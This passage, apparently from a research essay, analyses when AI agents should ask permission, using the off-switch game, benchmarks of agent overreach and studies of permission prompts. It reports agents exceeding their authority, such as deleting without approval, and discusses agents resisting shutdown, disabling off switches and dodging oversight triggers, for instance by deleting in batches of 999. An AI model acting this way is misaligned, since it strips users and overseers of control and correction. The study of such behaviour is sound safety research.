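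Suppose the agent is certain, correctly, that each deletion is worth 10 to Emily. Waiting for her approval is then worth at most 10 per deletion, the same as acting at once. If she mistakenly refuses with probability e, waiting is worth only 10(1 − e). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, for a robot that is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. In their model, Emily's agent therefore gains nothing by asking, and any doubt about her judgment is a reason to act without asking.

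But Emily had asked for suggestions, not deletions. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that exceeds its authority does wrong even if no harm follows. The user loses some control and trust, and at work may have to answer for what the agent did.

A defender of the off-switch model could reply that Emily's utility may depend on how her emails were deleted as well as on which ones. If she minds being bypassed, deleting without permission is worth less than 10 to her, and an agent that knows this will ask. The defender can then keep expected utility theory but has to give up the claim that permission is a kind of information. The off-switch game assigns the same value, U, to acting at once and acting after approval, while the revised version assigns a higher value to acting after approval. The agent in the revised version already knows Emily will say yes, and it asks because her "yes" makes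 the deletion authorized.

An agent that respects permission only because it is in doubt will ask less and less as it gets better at predicting its user. Real agents today may seldom be entitled to so much confidence, and so usually have some reason to ask, but this further defence weakens as their predictions improve.

In tests, AI agents often overreach without doing harm. Zhang and colleagues turned 44 documented cases into 286 tasks and ran four models on them in various set-ups. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the unauthorized action did direct harm and 20.8% when it did not, so a test that counted only harm would miss many violations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

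The rate of overstepping was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it did not. This doesn't show how much asking helps, because cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized action the agent proposed, which real users might not do.

### A penalty for acting without permission

A designer can make permission matter in itself by adding a penalty, K, whenever the agent acts without authorization. Suppose the agent is certain that nobody needs a folder and that the owner would allow its deletion. The agent loses K if it deletes the folder without permission, 2 if it asks first, and 5 if it leaves the folder in place.

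| Penalty K | Best choice if the owner can reply | Best choice if the owner is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delete | Delete |
| 3 | Ask | Delete |
| 10 | Ask | Leave |

A penalty's main advantage is that it allows exceptions. If a colleague's faulty program is overwriting the shared drive while the colleague sleeps, most people would want an agent to pause the program without waiting for permission. A penalty also fits into all the earlier calculations without changing their structure.

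However, nobody knows the right value of K, and a large enough expected benefit outweighs any finite penalty. An agent that greatly overestimates the benefit of its plan will therefore act without asking when it most needs a veto. A penalty also means the agent gains from a "yes" even if the person has not understood the request. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention charging the robot for disabling its off switch, but leave the idea for future work.

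### A fixed rule

A rule such as "never delete a folder without its owner's approval" removes the option instead of assigning it a penalty. The agent doesn't need to estimate K, and a mistaken belief about the benefits can't override the rule. Users can predict what the agent will do, and software outside the model can enforce the rule.

Permission rules are hard to write because people have to write them before they know the cases. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a hypothetical rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would frustrate a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and it would be too permissive for someone who never wants to share those details.

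Letting users write their own rules doesn't necessarily solve this. In Yan's experiment, people supervising an agent through a simulated day chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules only postponed the decision. The system also has to recognize which actions a rule covers. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences, and found that a "never" rule based on the model's labels would miss 14% of the tools it should stop.

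It can be just as hard to tell what a user has already permitted. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model approves or blocks many actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorize a mass deletion. The model let through 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as covered by something the user had said.

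A designer can reserve absolute rules for a few actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such rule, that auto mode should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found that the commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and automated review they can't inspect or control.

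### *DelegationBench*

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates requests for permission from requests for missing facts, which tests of clarifying questions usually count together. Each of its 156 scenarios gives a model an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse for some other reason, such as harm.

The set includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios, 12 for each of four features. The scenarios in a pair are meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes to move a thumbnail to the trash in one scenario, where it can be restored for 30 days, and to delete it permanently in the other. Ten models judged every scenario five times.

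| Feature | What changes | Change in how often models acted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The user asked for something narrower | −78 to −100 |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the action | −17 to −63 |
| Stakes | A mistake would do more harm | 0 to −65 |
| Visibility | Other people will see the result | −17 to +2 |

Scope had by far the largest effect. In one pair of scenarios, the proposed action was the same calendar change, but the user had asked for that change in one and only for a list of conflicts in the other. Three computer science students who labelled the scenarios were less strict than the models. Their votes for acting fell from 81% to 53% when the request was narrower, and most of them would still have acted in 8 of those 12 cases.

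These results show that models respond to what the user asked for, but not that they treat authority as separate from information. A user who asks only for a list of conflicts has also given evidence that they don't want the calendar changed. The figures for stakes and reversibility are less certain because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had chosen to ask for permission when it only judged the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 40.0% to 6.7%. The models could always ask, but the task no longer showed them a proposed action or mentioned permission, and the response format also changed. Any of these changes could explain the drop. Whatever the cause, a model's answers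 about a hypothetical action are a poor predictor of how often it will ask in practice.

When a run ended in a question, Pochampally replied with a plain approval. This was enough for 117 of the 120 questions that asked only for permission. The other 107 included some that suggested another option, some about timing, and some that sought both permission and a fact. After the same reply, the agent went ahead in three-quarters of the cases where it had sought both, but in only a third of those about timing, since a "yes" doesn't specify which of two times to use.

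The difficulty almost disappeared when the rules were explicit. Three models applied written policies that determined whether to act or ask, and their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, ranged from 97.3% to 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. This supports using fixed rules where someone can write them, but it doesn't show how well models infer the limits of an ordinary request.

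### Instructions that rest on a false assumption

A user can authorize an action on the basis of a mistake. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to delete a folder called "Q3 Drafts" and adds that it is empty, when its record shows one item. They propose that an action is licensed only if every claim it rests on meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

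- The claim is settled, because what the agent has seen shows that it is true.
- The user has resolved it, by answering the agent's question or by telling the agent to go ahead anyway.
- The agent has disclosed the doubt while the user can still undo the action.

Under the standard, the user can resolve the doubt about the folder either with a fact ("I've just moved that file") or by giving permission ("Delete it anyway"). Unlike the expected-loss rules, the standard contains no probabilities, so an agent that is 99% sure the folder is empty still has to look, ask or disclose. Zhao and colleagues point to a precedent in agency law, under which an agent who should realize that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it. The standard applies only when the user has delegated the action itself, so it doesn't cover Emily's inbox, where the deletions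 were not part of her request.

The researchers tested 36 earlier agents on instructions such as cancelling a named person's flight reservation.

| What the search showed | Share of runs in which the agent acted |
|---|---|
| One matching reservation | 80% |
| One reservation, and a count of two matches | 54% |
| Both reservations | 20% |

In the second and third rows, the agent had to ask which reservation the user meant before acting. Three newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) never acted in either case. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign that there was another, they acted in at least 93% of runs. Even a cautious agent won't ask if it sees no sign of a problem, so a safe system also needs searches that reveal other matching records.

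When the action was made reversible, the agents that had held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted after seeing the count, but 11 of them told the user about the other reservation in at most half of those runs. Telling the user would have justified relying on the undo option.

### How people answer permission requests

All of these schemes depend on how people respond when an agent asks. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so for unexpected requests. Two-thirds said they are less willing to approve an action that doesn't fit the task. Respondents were describing their own behavior and probably overstated their care, but they seem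 to consider both risk and scope.

The widely repeated figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts comes from a single sentence in Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. Anthropic did not say there how many users or prompts the figure covers or how it was measured. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97% and reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

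Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through without thinking. The rate alone can't show this, because it also depends on how many requests deserve approval. If b is the share of requests that the person should refuse, and v and w are the rates of wrong refusals and wrong approvals as before, then

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − v) + bw

If 70 of 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves the 930 good ones. A reviewer who approves 93% at random also approves about 930, including 65 bad ones. In the off-switch example, a perfect human and one who allows 90% of actions at random have the same approval rate, but waiting is worth 9 with the perfect human and 3.6 with the random one.

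Researchers have to measure responses to good and bad requests separately to tell such reviewers apart. Yan did so with people who approved actions one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares a conventional prompt with designs that give more information about a request. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

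| Experiment | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 94.1% | 40.3% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% |
| Same experiment, best design | 85.8% | 24.2% |
| Anthropic, planted command | Not given | 86.4% |

Anthropic's test result is much better evidence of careless review than its 97% approval rate. With w = 0.864 and no wrong vetoes, waiting in the off-switch example would be worth about 4.7, barely more than the 4 from acting at once. But the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default. In the same test, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands.

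Better permission prompts can reduce unsafe approvals. In the experiment on forbidden workflows, most of the reduction came from giving people more information. If a prompt shows only a command, such as "python3 setup.py", approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports of damaged files partly to prompts that did not explain the effects of a command. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with deliberately faulty proposals and recording how long they take and how often they edit or reject a request.

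Approving a "bad" request is not always clearly a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, and 35% of the people who approved actions one at a time agreed to one such action, adding travel insurance for $12. Their "yes" was wrong as a guess about what the original request covered, but it still authorized the purchase because they were entitled to spend the money.

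## Mistakes the agent cannot foresee

The rules for when to ask rely on the agent's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the folder agent puts q at 0.001 for a large batch of folders, but someone needs one in ten of them. The agent values a correct answer at 0.1, far below the 2 it would lose by asking, so it deletes without asking. Each deletion loses 10 on average, 8 more than asking would have lost.

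### Why a confident agent sees little value in asking

An answer can never seem worth more to an agent than the loss the agent expects from acting. To prove this, measure every loss against the best possible result in the same state, so that no loss is below zero. Let a\* be the option with the lowest expected loss under the agent's belief. Then

VoI = E[loss from a\*] − E[loss after the answer] ≤ E[loss from a\*] ≤ qL

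The first inequality holds because the loss after the answer can't be negative. The second holds because a\* is at least as good as acting, which has an expected loss of qL. Every expectation uses the agent's belief, so the human's knowledge can't raise the estimate above qL.

The table shows what happens as the agent's q falls while the true frequency stays at 0.1.

| Agent's q | Best option without asking | Agent's estimate of the answer's value | Actual value | What the agent does |
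|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Leave | 4.5 | 4.5 | Ask |
| 0.03 | Delete | 3 | 10 | Ask |
| 0.01 | Delete | 1 | 10 | Delete |
| 0.001 | Delete | 0.1 | 10 | Delete |

Overconfidence lowers the agent's estimate of how much a human's answer would help but raises how much it would actually help, because an agent that is about to delete a folder can do more harm by being wrong than one that would leave it alone.

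The off-switch game has the same limit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting for a rational human is the smaller of two amounts: the robot's expected gain from good actions and its expected loss from harmful ones. In the earlier example, where the action yields 10 or −50, these amounts were 9 and 5, so waiting gained the robot 5. If the robot puts the probability of harm at 0.001 instead of 0.1, waiting gains it only 0.05. It will then act without waiting if it thinks the human errs more than 0.5% of the time, compared with 36% before.

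An agent also sees no value in asking if it thinks it already knows everything the human knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent that does know this much never needs to wait for permission. Even an agent that knows less should sometimes act alone. In the paper's example, an agent has code for deleting files, but only the human knows which operating system the computer runs. Code for the old system fails harmlessly on the new one, while code for the new system crashes the old one. Always waiting for approval has an average payoff of 1. Running old code at once and waiting only with new code has an average payoff of 1.75. These results assume that the agent is right about what it and the human know, but an agent that wrongly believes it knows everything the human knows will be just as unwilling to wait.

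### Wrong, excluded and missing possibilities

An agent can be confidently wrong because it assigns the wrong probabilities to the right possibilities, assigns zero probability to a true possibility, or has never thought of that possibility. Better calibration helps with wrong probabilities. If 10% of the folders in the batch are needed and the designer asks owners about 50 of them, there is only a 0.5% chance that none of the 50 are needed. The designer can then use the owners' answers to correct the agent's q.

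A calibrated agent can still make mistakes about particular groups of folders, because calibration is an average. Suppose the agent assigns q = 0.001 to each of 10,000 folders and someone needs ten of them, so the agent is perfectly calibrated. If all ten are among the 100 finance folders, the true frequency for finance is 0.1, and the agent should ask about every finance folder.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues call a model's confident mistakes "unknown unknowns". For example, a model trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats may be sure that a white dog is a cat. Their method groups a model's confident predictions by similar features, has a person check some from each group, and concentrates on groups where mistakes turn up. It would find the problem with finance folders if one group consisted mainly of predictions about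 them.

A probability of zero is harder to correct, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. If the agent is certain that folders named "temp" are disposable, it will treat an owner's objection as a mistake. Someone has to change the model itself, but they may see no reason to, because a zero looks perfectly calibrated until the harm first occurs.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) distinguishes possibilities a person has excluded from ones the person has never conceived. It illustrates the first with French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors knew about yellow fever but did not connect it with the bowls, where the mosquitoes that carried it were breeding. Columbus is an example of the second, because he could plan for shipwreck or for reaching India but not for finding a continent that Europeans didn't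 know existed.

The folder agent might never have considered that a payroll program reads one of the folders every month. It then has no probability of that to calibrate and doesn't know to ask about it. It may ask whether anyone needs the folder, get an honest "no" from an owner who has never heard of the payroll program, and delete the folder.

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) study agents that learn in a simulator that leaves out something important. Such an agent may be unable to tell a dangerous situation from a safe one. Their method uses people's corrections and demonstrations to predict where this will happen, so a person still has to notice the difference.

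### What unawareness does to beliefs

In the theory of growing awareness, a state specifies the outcome of every available act. With two acts (delete and leave) and two outcomes (no harm and a lost file), there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third outcome, such as a broken payroll program, raises the number to 3² = 9. Ordinary Bayesian learning can only rule states out, so it can't add the five new ones.

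Under Karni and Vierø's rule, an agent that discovers a new possibility should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose an agent assigns 0.9 to "nobody needs the folder" and 0.1 to "someone does", then discovers a third possibility and gives it 0.2. The first two become 0.72 and 0.08, still in a ratio of 9 to 1. The rule doesn't specify how much probability the new possibility should get. It also gives the agent no reason to ask beforehand, because agents in this model always act as if they have already thought of everything.

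*Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) drops that assumption by adding an outcome called "none of the above". In the paper's example, a patient chooses between two drugs, each of which may succeed, fail or have an unforeseen side effect. This makes nine states, of which the patient can fully describe only four. The patient assigns a probability to the states that contain a surprise and a utility to the unknown outcome. That utility is low for someone who fears surprises and high for someone who looks forward to them.

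A discovery does not always make a person feel less ignorant. Exploring an unknown region leaves fewer regions to explore, but learning the structure of DNA raised many new questions. An agent that has just been surprised for the first time may therefore have reason to expect more surprises.

### Carey's argument about faulty goals

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can remove an agent's reason to obey. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game.

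In Carey's example, a number θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. The agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In a tenth of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the agent thinks the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1.

The human's orders affect the agent only as evidence about θ. The faulty agent prefers the risky option whatever θ is, so an order can't change its choice and has no value to it. The agent loses 50 when θ = 1, which happens 5% of the time and subtracts 2.5 from the average result. No other case is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores that too.

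Defenders of the off-switch game can reply that its theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires correct beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, and they leave faulty models to future work.

Another reply is that the agent should have doubted its reward function. Humans in Carey's game give a wrong order less than 1% of the time. If the faulty agent had allowed a 10% chance of a reversed sign, a shutdown order would have raised the probability that continuing loses 50 from 5% to at least about 84%, and the agent would have obeyed. But this works only if the designer thought of reversed signs. Carey argues that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

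A trial period may not reveal the fault either. In the one Carey considers, the agent follows the human's suggestions, and afterwards acts for itself only if it predicted them well. Suppose the folder agent can't tell archiving from deleting and records both as "remove". It watches the user archive a hundred folders and correctly predicts "remove" every time. It passes the test, then deletes the next hundred folders.

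### Fully updated deference

An agent that defers only because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn. Critics of CIRL call this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a designer builds an agent to believe that its user wants to delete all folders older than either one year or two years. The agent asks which, and the user says two. The agent now has no doubts, and deletes a three-year-old folder containing the only signed copy of a contract. If the user tries to stop it, the agent learns nothing it considers relevant.

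A capable agent might resist being switched off before it has finished learning. When a human reaches for the off switch, the agent can allow the shutdown, or it can stay on, find out what the human wants and act on that. It will prefer to stay on if it trusts its own way of learning. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information, but they also note that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the agent's sources of information as well as its calibration.

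*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange between Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that the problem arises only if the agent's initial beliefs rule out the truth, which a designer should never allow. If those beliefs rule out the exact truth but include something that gives people 99.9% of what they want, people would probably still do far better than without the agent. Russell also argued that staying on to learn is an action, so the agent should ask permission to stay on unless doing so is certain to be harmless.

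Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning well before it is certain, once it expects to lose more by gathering information than it would gain. The folder agent does this at q = 0.02. Yudkowsky expects that, with any learning rule anyone can now write down, the agent's beliefs at that point will be far from what people want. A perfect learning rule would give the agent the right goals but would not make it willing to accept correction.

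The disagreement is mainly about whether an agent could end up with a badly wrong model that no evidence would correct. Russell's 99.9% reply addresses small errors, but in Carey's example a reversed sign, a single character of code, makes a loss of 50 look like a gain of 54. Even an agent too weak to resist shutdown has a mild form of this problem if it stops asking once it estimates that further answers are worthless.

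### What the remedies cost

A remedy has to make the agent ask, or limit the damage, even when the agent calculates that there is no need. The table compares several policies for a folder with q = 0.001, assuming that the owner always answers correctly and the agent follows the answer.

| Policy | Expected loss if q is right | Expected loss if the true frequency is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 0.1 | 10 |
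| Ask about a random 10% of folders | 0.29 | 9.2 |
| Ask when an outside trigger applies | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| Ask about every folder | 2 | 2 |
| Move every folder to a recycle bin | 0.006 | 0.6 |

Random questions take little of the human's time, but they prevent few mistakes directly. They are mainly useful because the answers show the true frequency of mistakes, which is why Kiyani and colleagues include them in their algorithm. If the agent asks about a random share μ of folders, it deletes an average of (1 − μ)/μ needed folders before it first asks about a needed one. That is nine folders if μ = 10% and 99 if μ = 1%, however rare needed folders are. The first such question comes too late if a single mistake would be a disaster.

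The agent must also accept the answers. If it thinks owners are wrong 5% of the time, the reply "someone needs it" raises q only from 0.001 to 0.019, and the agent deletes the folder anyway. The designer should therefore make the owner's reply binding in these cases, so that the agent defers to the owner instead of only asking for information. Open questions also reveal more than closed ones. "Is there any reason to keep this?" gives an owner who knows about the payroll program a chance to mention it.

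An outside trigger is a condition, such as a folder containing more than 1,000 files, that makes the agent ask regardless of its own q. In the table, the trigger is assumed to apply to a fifth of folders and catch 60% of the needed ones. A trigger can catch cases the agent has ruled out or never thought of, but only if the designer's condition happens to cover them.

An agent may also find a way around a trigger, for example by deleting files in batches of 999, because it treats the question as a pointless delay. Carey found the same weakness in built-in shutdown commands. If the agent had to obey the command, the human could get an average result of 0.9. But the faulty agent avoided the state in which the command worked if it could, and the average became negative again. A large reward for shutting down made even a sound agent shut itself down. When the reward exactly offset what the agent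 would lose by shutting down, even the slightest benefit from avoiding the command made the approach fail.

Carey therefore recommends giving the agent a small, separate shutdown module whose code people can verify, and a slight incentive to keep that module. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the agent's task. An emergency stop helps only if a person notices the problem in time.

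A rule that the agent must ask before any permanent deletion applies to every folder. It loses 1.9 on each folder where the agent's q was right and saves 8 on each folder where the true frequency is 0.1, so it is better on average if more than about 19% of folders are of the second kind. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold falls to about 1%.

Using a recycle bin leads to a much smaller loss. As before, restoring a needed folder loses 6, and the figures in the table hold only if someone always notices in time. The bin also helps when a folder is needed for a reason nobody thought of, since the payroll team can restore the folder when its program fails. It doesn't help if nobody notices the harm until the bin has been emptied, or if the agent wrongly believes that an action is reversible.

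Formal versions of such rules still depend on some knowledge of what people want. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an agent does no harm on average if it meets three conditions:

- It always shuts down when told to.
- It makes sure that the human orders a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse.
- Shutting it down does no harm on average.

An agent can meet the first condition without knowing what the human values, but it needs that knowledge to be sure of meeting the other two. Carey and Everitt suggest that training agents to prefer small or reversible effects could approximate the third.

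Reserving some probability for outcomes the agent hasn't listed makes its calculation more cautious. For example, the designer might add a 1% chance that deleting the folder causes an unlisted harm with a loss of 300.

| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Delete | 3.1 |
| Leave | 4.9 |
| Ask whether anyone needs the folder | 5.0 |
| Ask for any reason to keep it | 2.0 |

The agent should now ask, but only if the owner knows about the unlisted harm and the question gives them a chance to mention it. Both the 1% and the 300 are guesses. If they are too low, the agent deletes as before, and if they are too high, it asks about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies reduces its usefulness, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

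The agent could instead ignore probabilities and minimize its worst-case regret. The largest possible regret is 100 for deleting, 5 for leaving and 2 for asking, so the agent asks about every folder, even if q is one in a million. If the query cost rises above 5, the agent leaves every folder in place and never clears the drive. This method protects against wrong probabilities, including mistaken zeros, but outcomes missing from the agent's list still don't affect the calculation. Adding a catch-all for unlisted outcomes, with no limit on its loss, doesn't solve this, because leaving a folder or asking about it could also have unforeseen consequences. Every option would then have unlimited worst-case regret, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

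## How the best ask rate changes with stakes, reliability and competence

If an agent's probabilities are sound, decision theory makes definite predictions about its ask rate, the share of cases in which it asks or defers. The main influences are the stakes L, the human error rate e and the agent's competence (how low q is across the cases it handles). The best ask rate does not always rise with the stakes or fall as the agent gets better at its work, though one might expect both.

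### Higher stakes without a safe fallback

Suppose an agent has to file each contract under one of two clients, and a misfiled contract loses L whether the agent or the human makes the mistake. There is no safe fallback, so the rule from learning to defer applies, and the agent should defer to the human when q is above c/L + e.

The ask rate also depends on how q varies between contracts. The agent always picks the more likely client, so q never exceeds 0.5. If q is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the ask rate is 1 − 2(c/L + e). The table gives this rate for c = 2.

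| Stakes L | Person always right | Person wrong 5% of the time | Person wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 96% | 86% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 89.6% | 59.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 60% |

With e = 0.05, raising L from 10 to 100 adds 36 percentage points to the ask rate, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds fewer than four. At very high stakes the query cost hardly matters, and the agent should defer whenever the person is less likely than the agent to be wrong. Raising L further has little effect because it makes the agent's mistakes and the person's mistakes worse by the same amount.

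For any distribution of q, increasing L never lowers the ask rate, and increasing c or e never raises it. The percentages, however, depend on q being evenly spread. If q were 0.01 for half of the contracts and 0.4 for the rest, with e = 0.05, the ask rate would be 50% at every L above about 6.

### The range of stakes in which asking pays

A safe fallback changes the prediction. In the folder example, with q = 0.1 and F = 5, leaving the folder has an expected loss of 4.5 at any stakes. If the owner is always right, asking has an expected loss of 2, which is lower than that of leaving at any stakes and lower than that of deleting for every L above 20, with no upper limit.

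If the owner is wrong with probability e, asking and following the answer has an expected loss of

c + (1 − q)eF + qeL

The last term is the loss from wrong deletions that the owner approved, and it grows with the stakes. With e = 0.1, the total is 2.45 + 0.01L. That is less than the 0.1L from deleting when L is above about 27, and less than the 4.5 from leaving the folder when L is below 205. In general, asking pays when

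[c + (1 − q)eF] / [q(1 − e)] < L < [(1 − q)(1 − e)F − c] / (qe)

| Owner's error rate e | Asking pays above L = | Asking pays below L = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 21 | 2,455 |
| 0.05 | 23 | 455 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 205 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 80 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never |

As the owner gets less reliable, the lower limit hardly changes but the upper limit falls quickly. Above the upper limit, the agent should leave the folder alone or find a more reliable check. At L = 1,000, asking the owner is worthwhile only if the owner is wrong less than 2.4% of the time.

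Asking a second person doesn't help here. Suppose the agent does so whenever the first person says that nobody needs the folder, and deletes it only if both agree. Each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently. Even before counting wrong deletions, the expected loss from asking the questions and mistakenly keeping disposable folders is about 4.5, so the agent would do just as well to leave the folder alone. A single check that loses 3 but is wrong only 1% of the time would be worthwhile up to L = 1,455.

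The upper limit assumes that the owner is no more careful when more is at stake. If the error rate halved every time L doubled, the expected loss from wrong approvals would stay the same and the limit would disappear. Some people probably take more care, but a designer shouldn't count on that, because testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands.

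A safe fallback makes the ask rate across many folders rise and then fall. In the table, q is again spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, with c = 2 and e = 0.05.

| Stakes L | Ask rate without a safe fallback | Ask rate if the agent can leave the folder (F = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 54% |
| 25 | 74% | 73% |
| 100 | 86% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1% |

An agent that seldom asks may therefore be right to do so when the stakes are very low or very high. It should mostly act without asking when they are very low, and mostly take no action when they are very high.

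When a system cannot choose its safe fallback, its ask rate can rise with the stakes and then level off. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. The test assigned a loss of 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. As the loss for a missed warm day increased from 1 to 500, the share of days sent for review rose from 1.7% and levelled off at 44%. About 45% of the test days were cool enough, so by then the system was probably reviewing nearly every day that the classifier had called safe.

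Those simulated experts were always right. Yu and colleagues also tested experts who were wrong 30% of the time, using a system that accounted for their errors and a loss of 100 for each missed warm day. The review rate fell only to 36.8%, and the average loss was 1.56 a day. A program that never asked anyone but issued warnings more readily lost 0.60 a day. The reviewing system kept consulting the unreliable experts because it could not issue a warning on its own when the classifier predicted a safe day.

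### A more competent agent

Suppose the stakes stay at L = 100 and the agent improves. With c = 2, e = 0.05 and no safe fallback, the agent should defer when q is above 0.07. The table assumes that q is spread evenly from 0 to a maximum that falls as the agent improves.

| Highest q | Errors if the agent never defers | Ask rate | Errors if it defers when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 86% | 4.8% |
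| 0.2 | 10% | 65% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 30% | 4.0% |
| 0.07 | 3.5% | 0% | 3.5% |

The ask rate reaches zero while the agent is still making mistakes. If q were 0.07 in every case, the agent would be wrong 7% of the time and should still never ask, even though the person is wrong only 5% of the time. Asking would reduce the expected loss from errors by 2, but the question itself would add a loss of 2.

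Greater competence mainly reduces the number of questions the agent asks and has much less effect on the final error rate. Between the first row and the last, the agent's own errors fall by 86%, but the errors that remain after deferral fall by only about a quarter. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives a similar result from a simple model of a worker who checks an AI system's drafts. The worker spends less time checking as the drafts improve, so the proportion of finished drafts that still contain an error stays the same. That proportion begins to fall only when the original drafts are so good that checking would take more time than it saves. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to fix it and 600 to deal with one that slips through, this happens when about 0.85% of the original drafts contain an error.

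Lijo uses a standard statistical rule to estimate how much evidence is needed to show that an agent has reached such a point. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold, an operator needs to check about 3/threshold cases in a row and find them all correct. A threshold of 7% requires 42 cases. With L = 1,000 and a person who is always right, the threshold is 0.2%, which requires about 1,500.

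A better agent doesn't always ask less, because people tend to give it harder work. The agent whose q runs from 0 to 0.1 has an ask rate of 30%. If its manager assigns it harder cases, with q running up to 0.2, the rate goes back to 65%. If the cases are no harder but the stakes rise to L = 1,000, the rate rises to 48%. Harder cases can also reduce the ask rate if people find them harder too. With q running up to 0.2 and e at 0.15, the agent should ask in only 15% of cases.

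The number of questions can rise even while the ask rate falls. An agent that handles 100 cases and defers in 86% of them sends 86 to a person. If the agent improves enough to handle 1,000 cases and defers in 30% of them, it sends 300. The extra questions may tire the person and raise e.

### Workers who refer hard problems upward

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, studies a similar arrangement among people in a firm. When it is costly to match each problem in advance with someone who can solve it, it makes sense for production workers to learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists.

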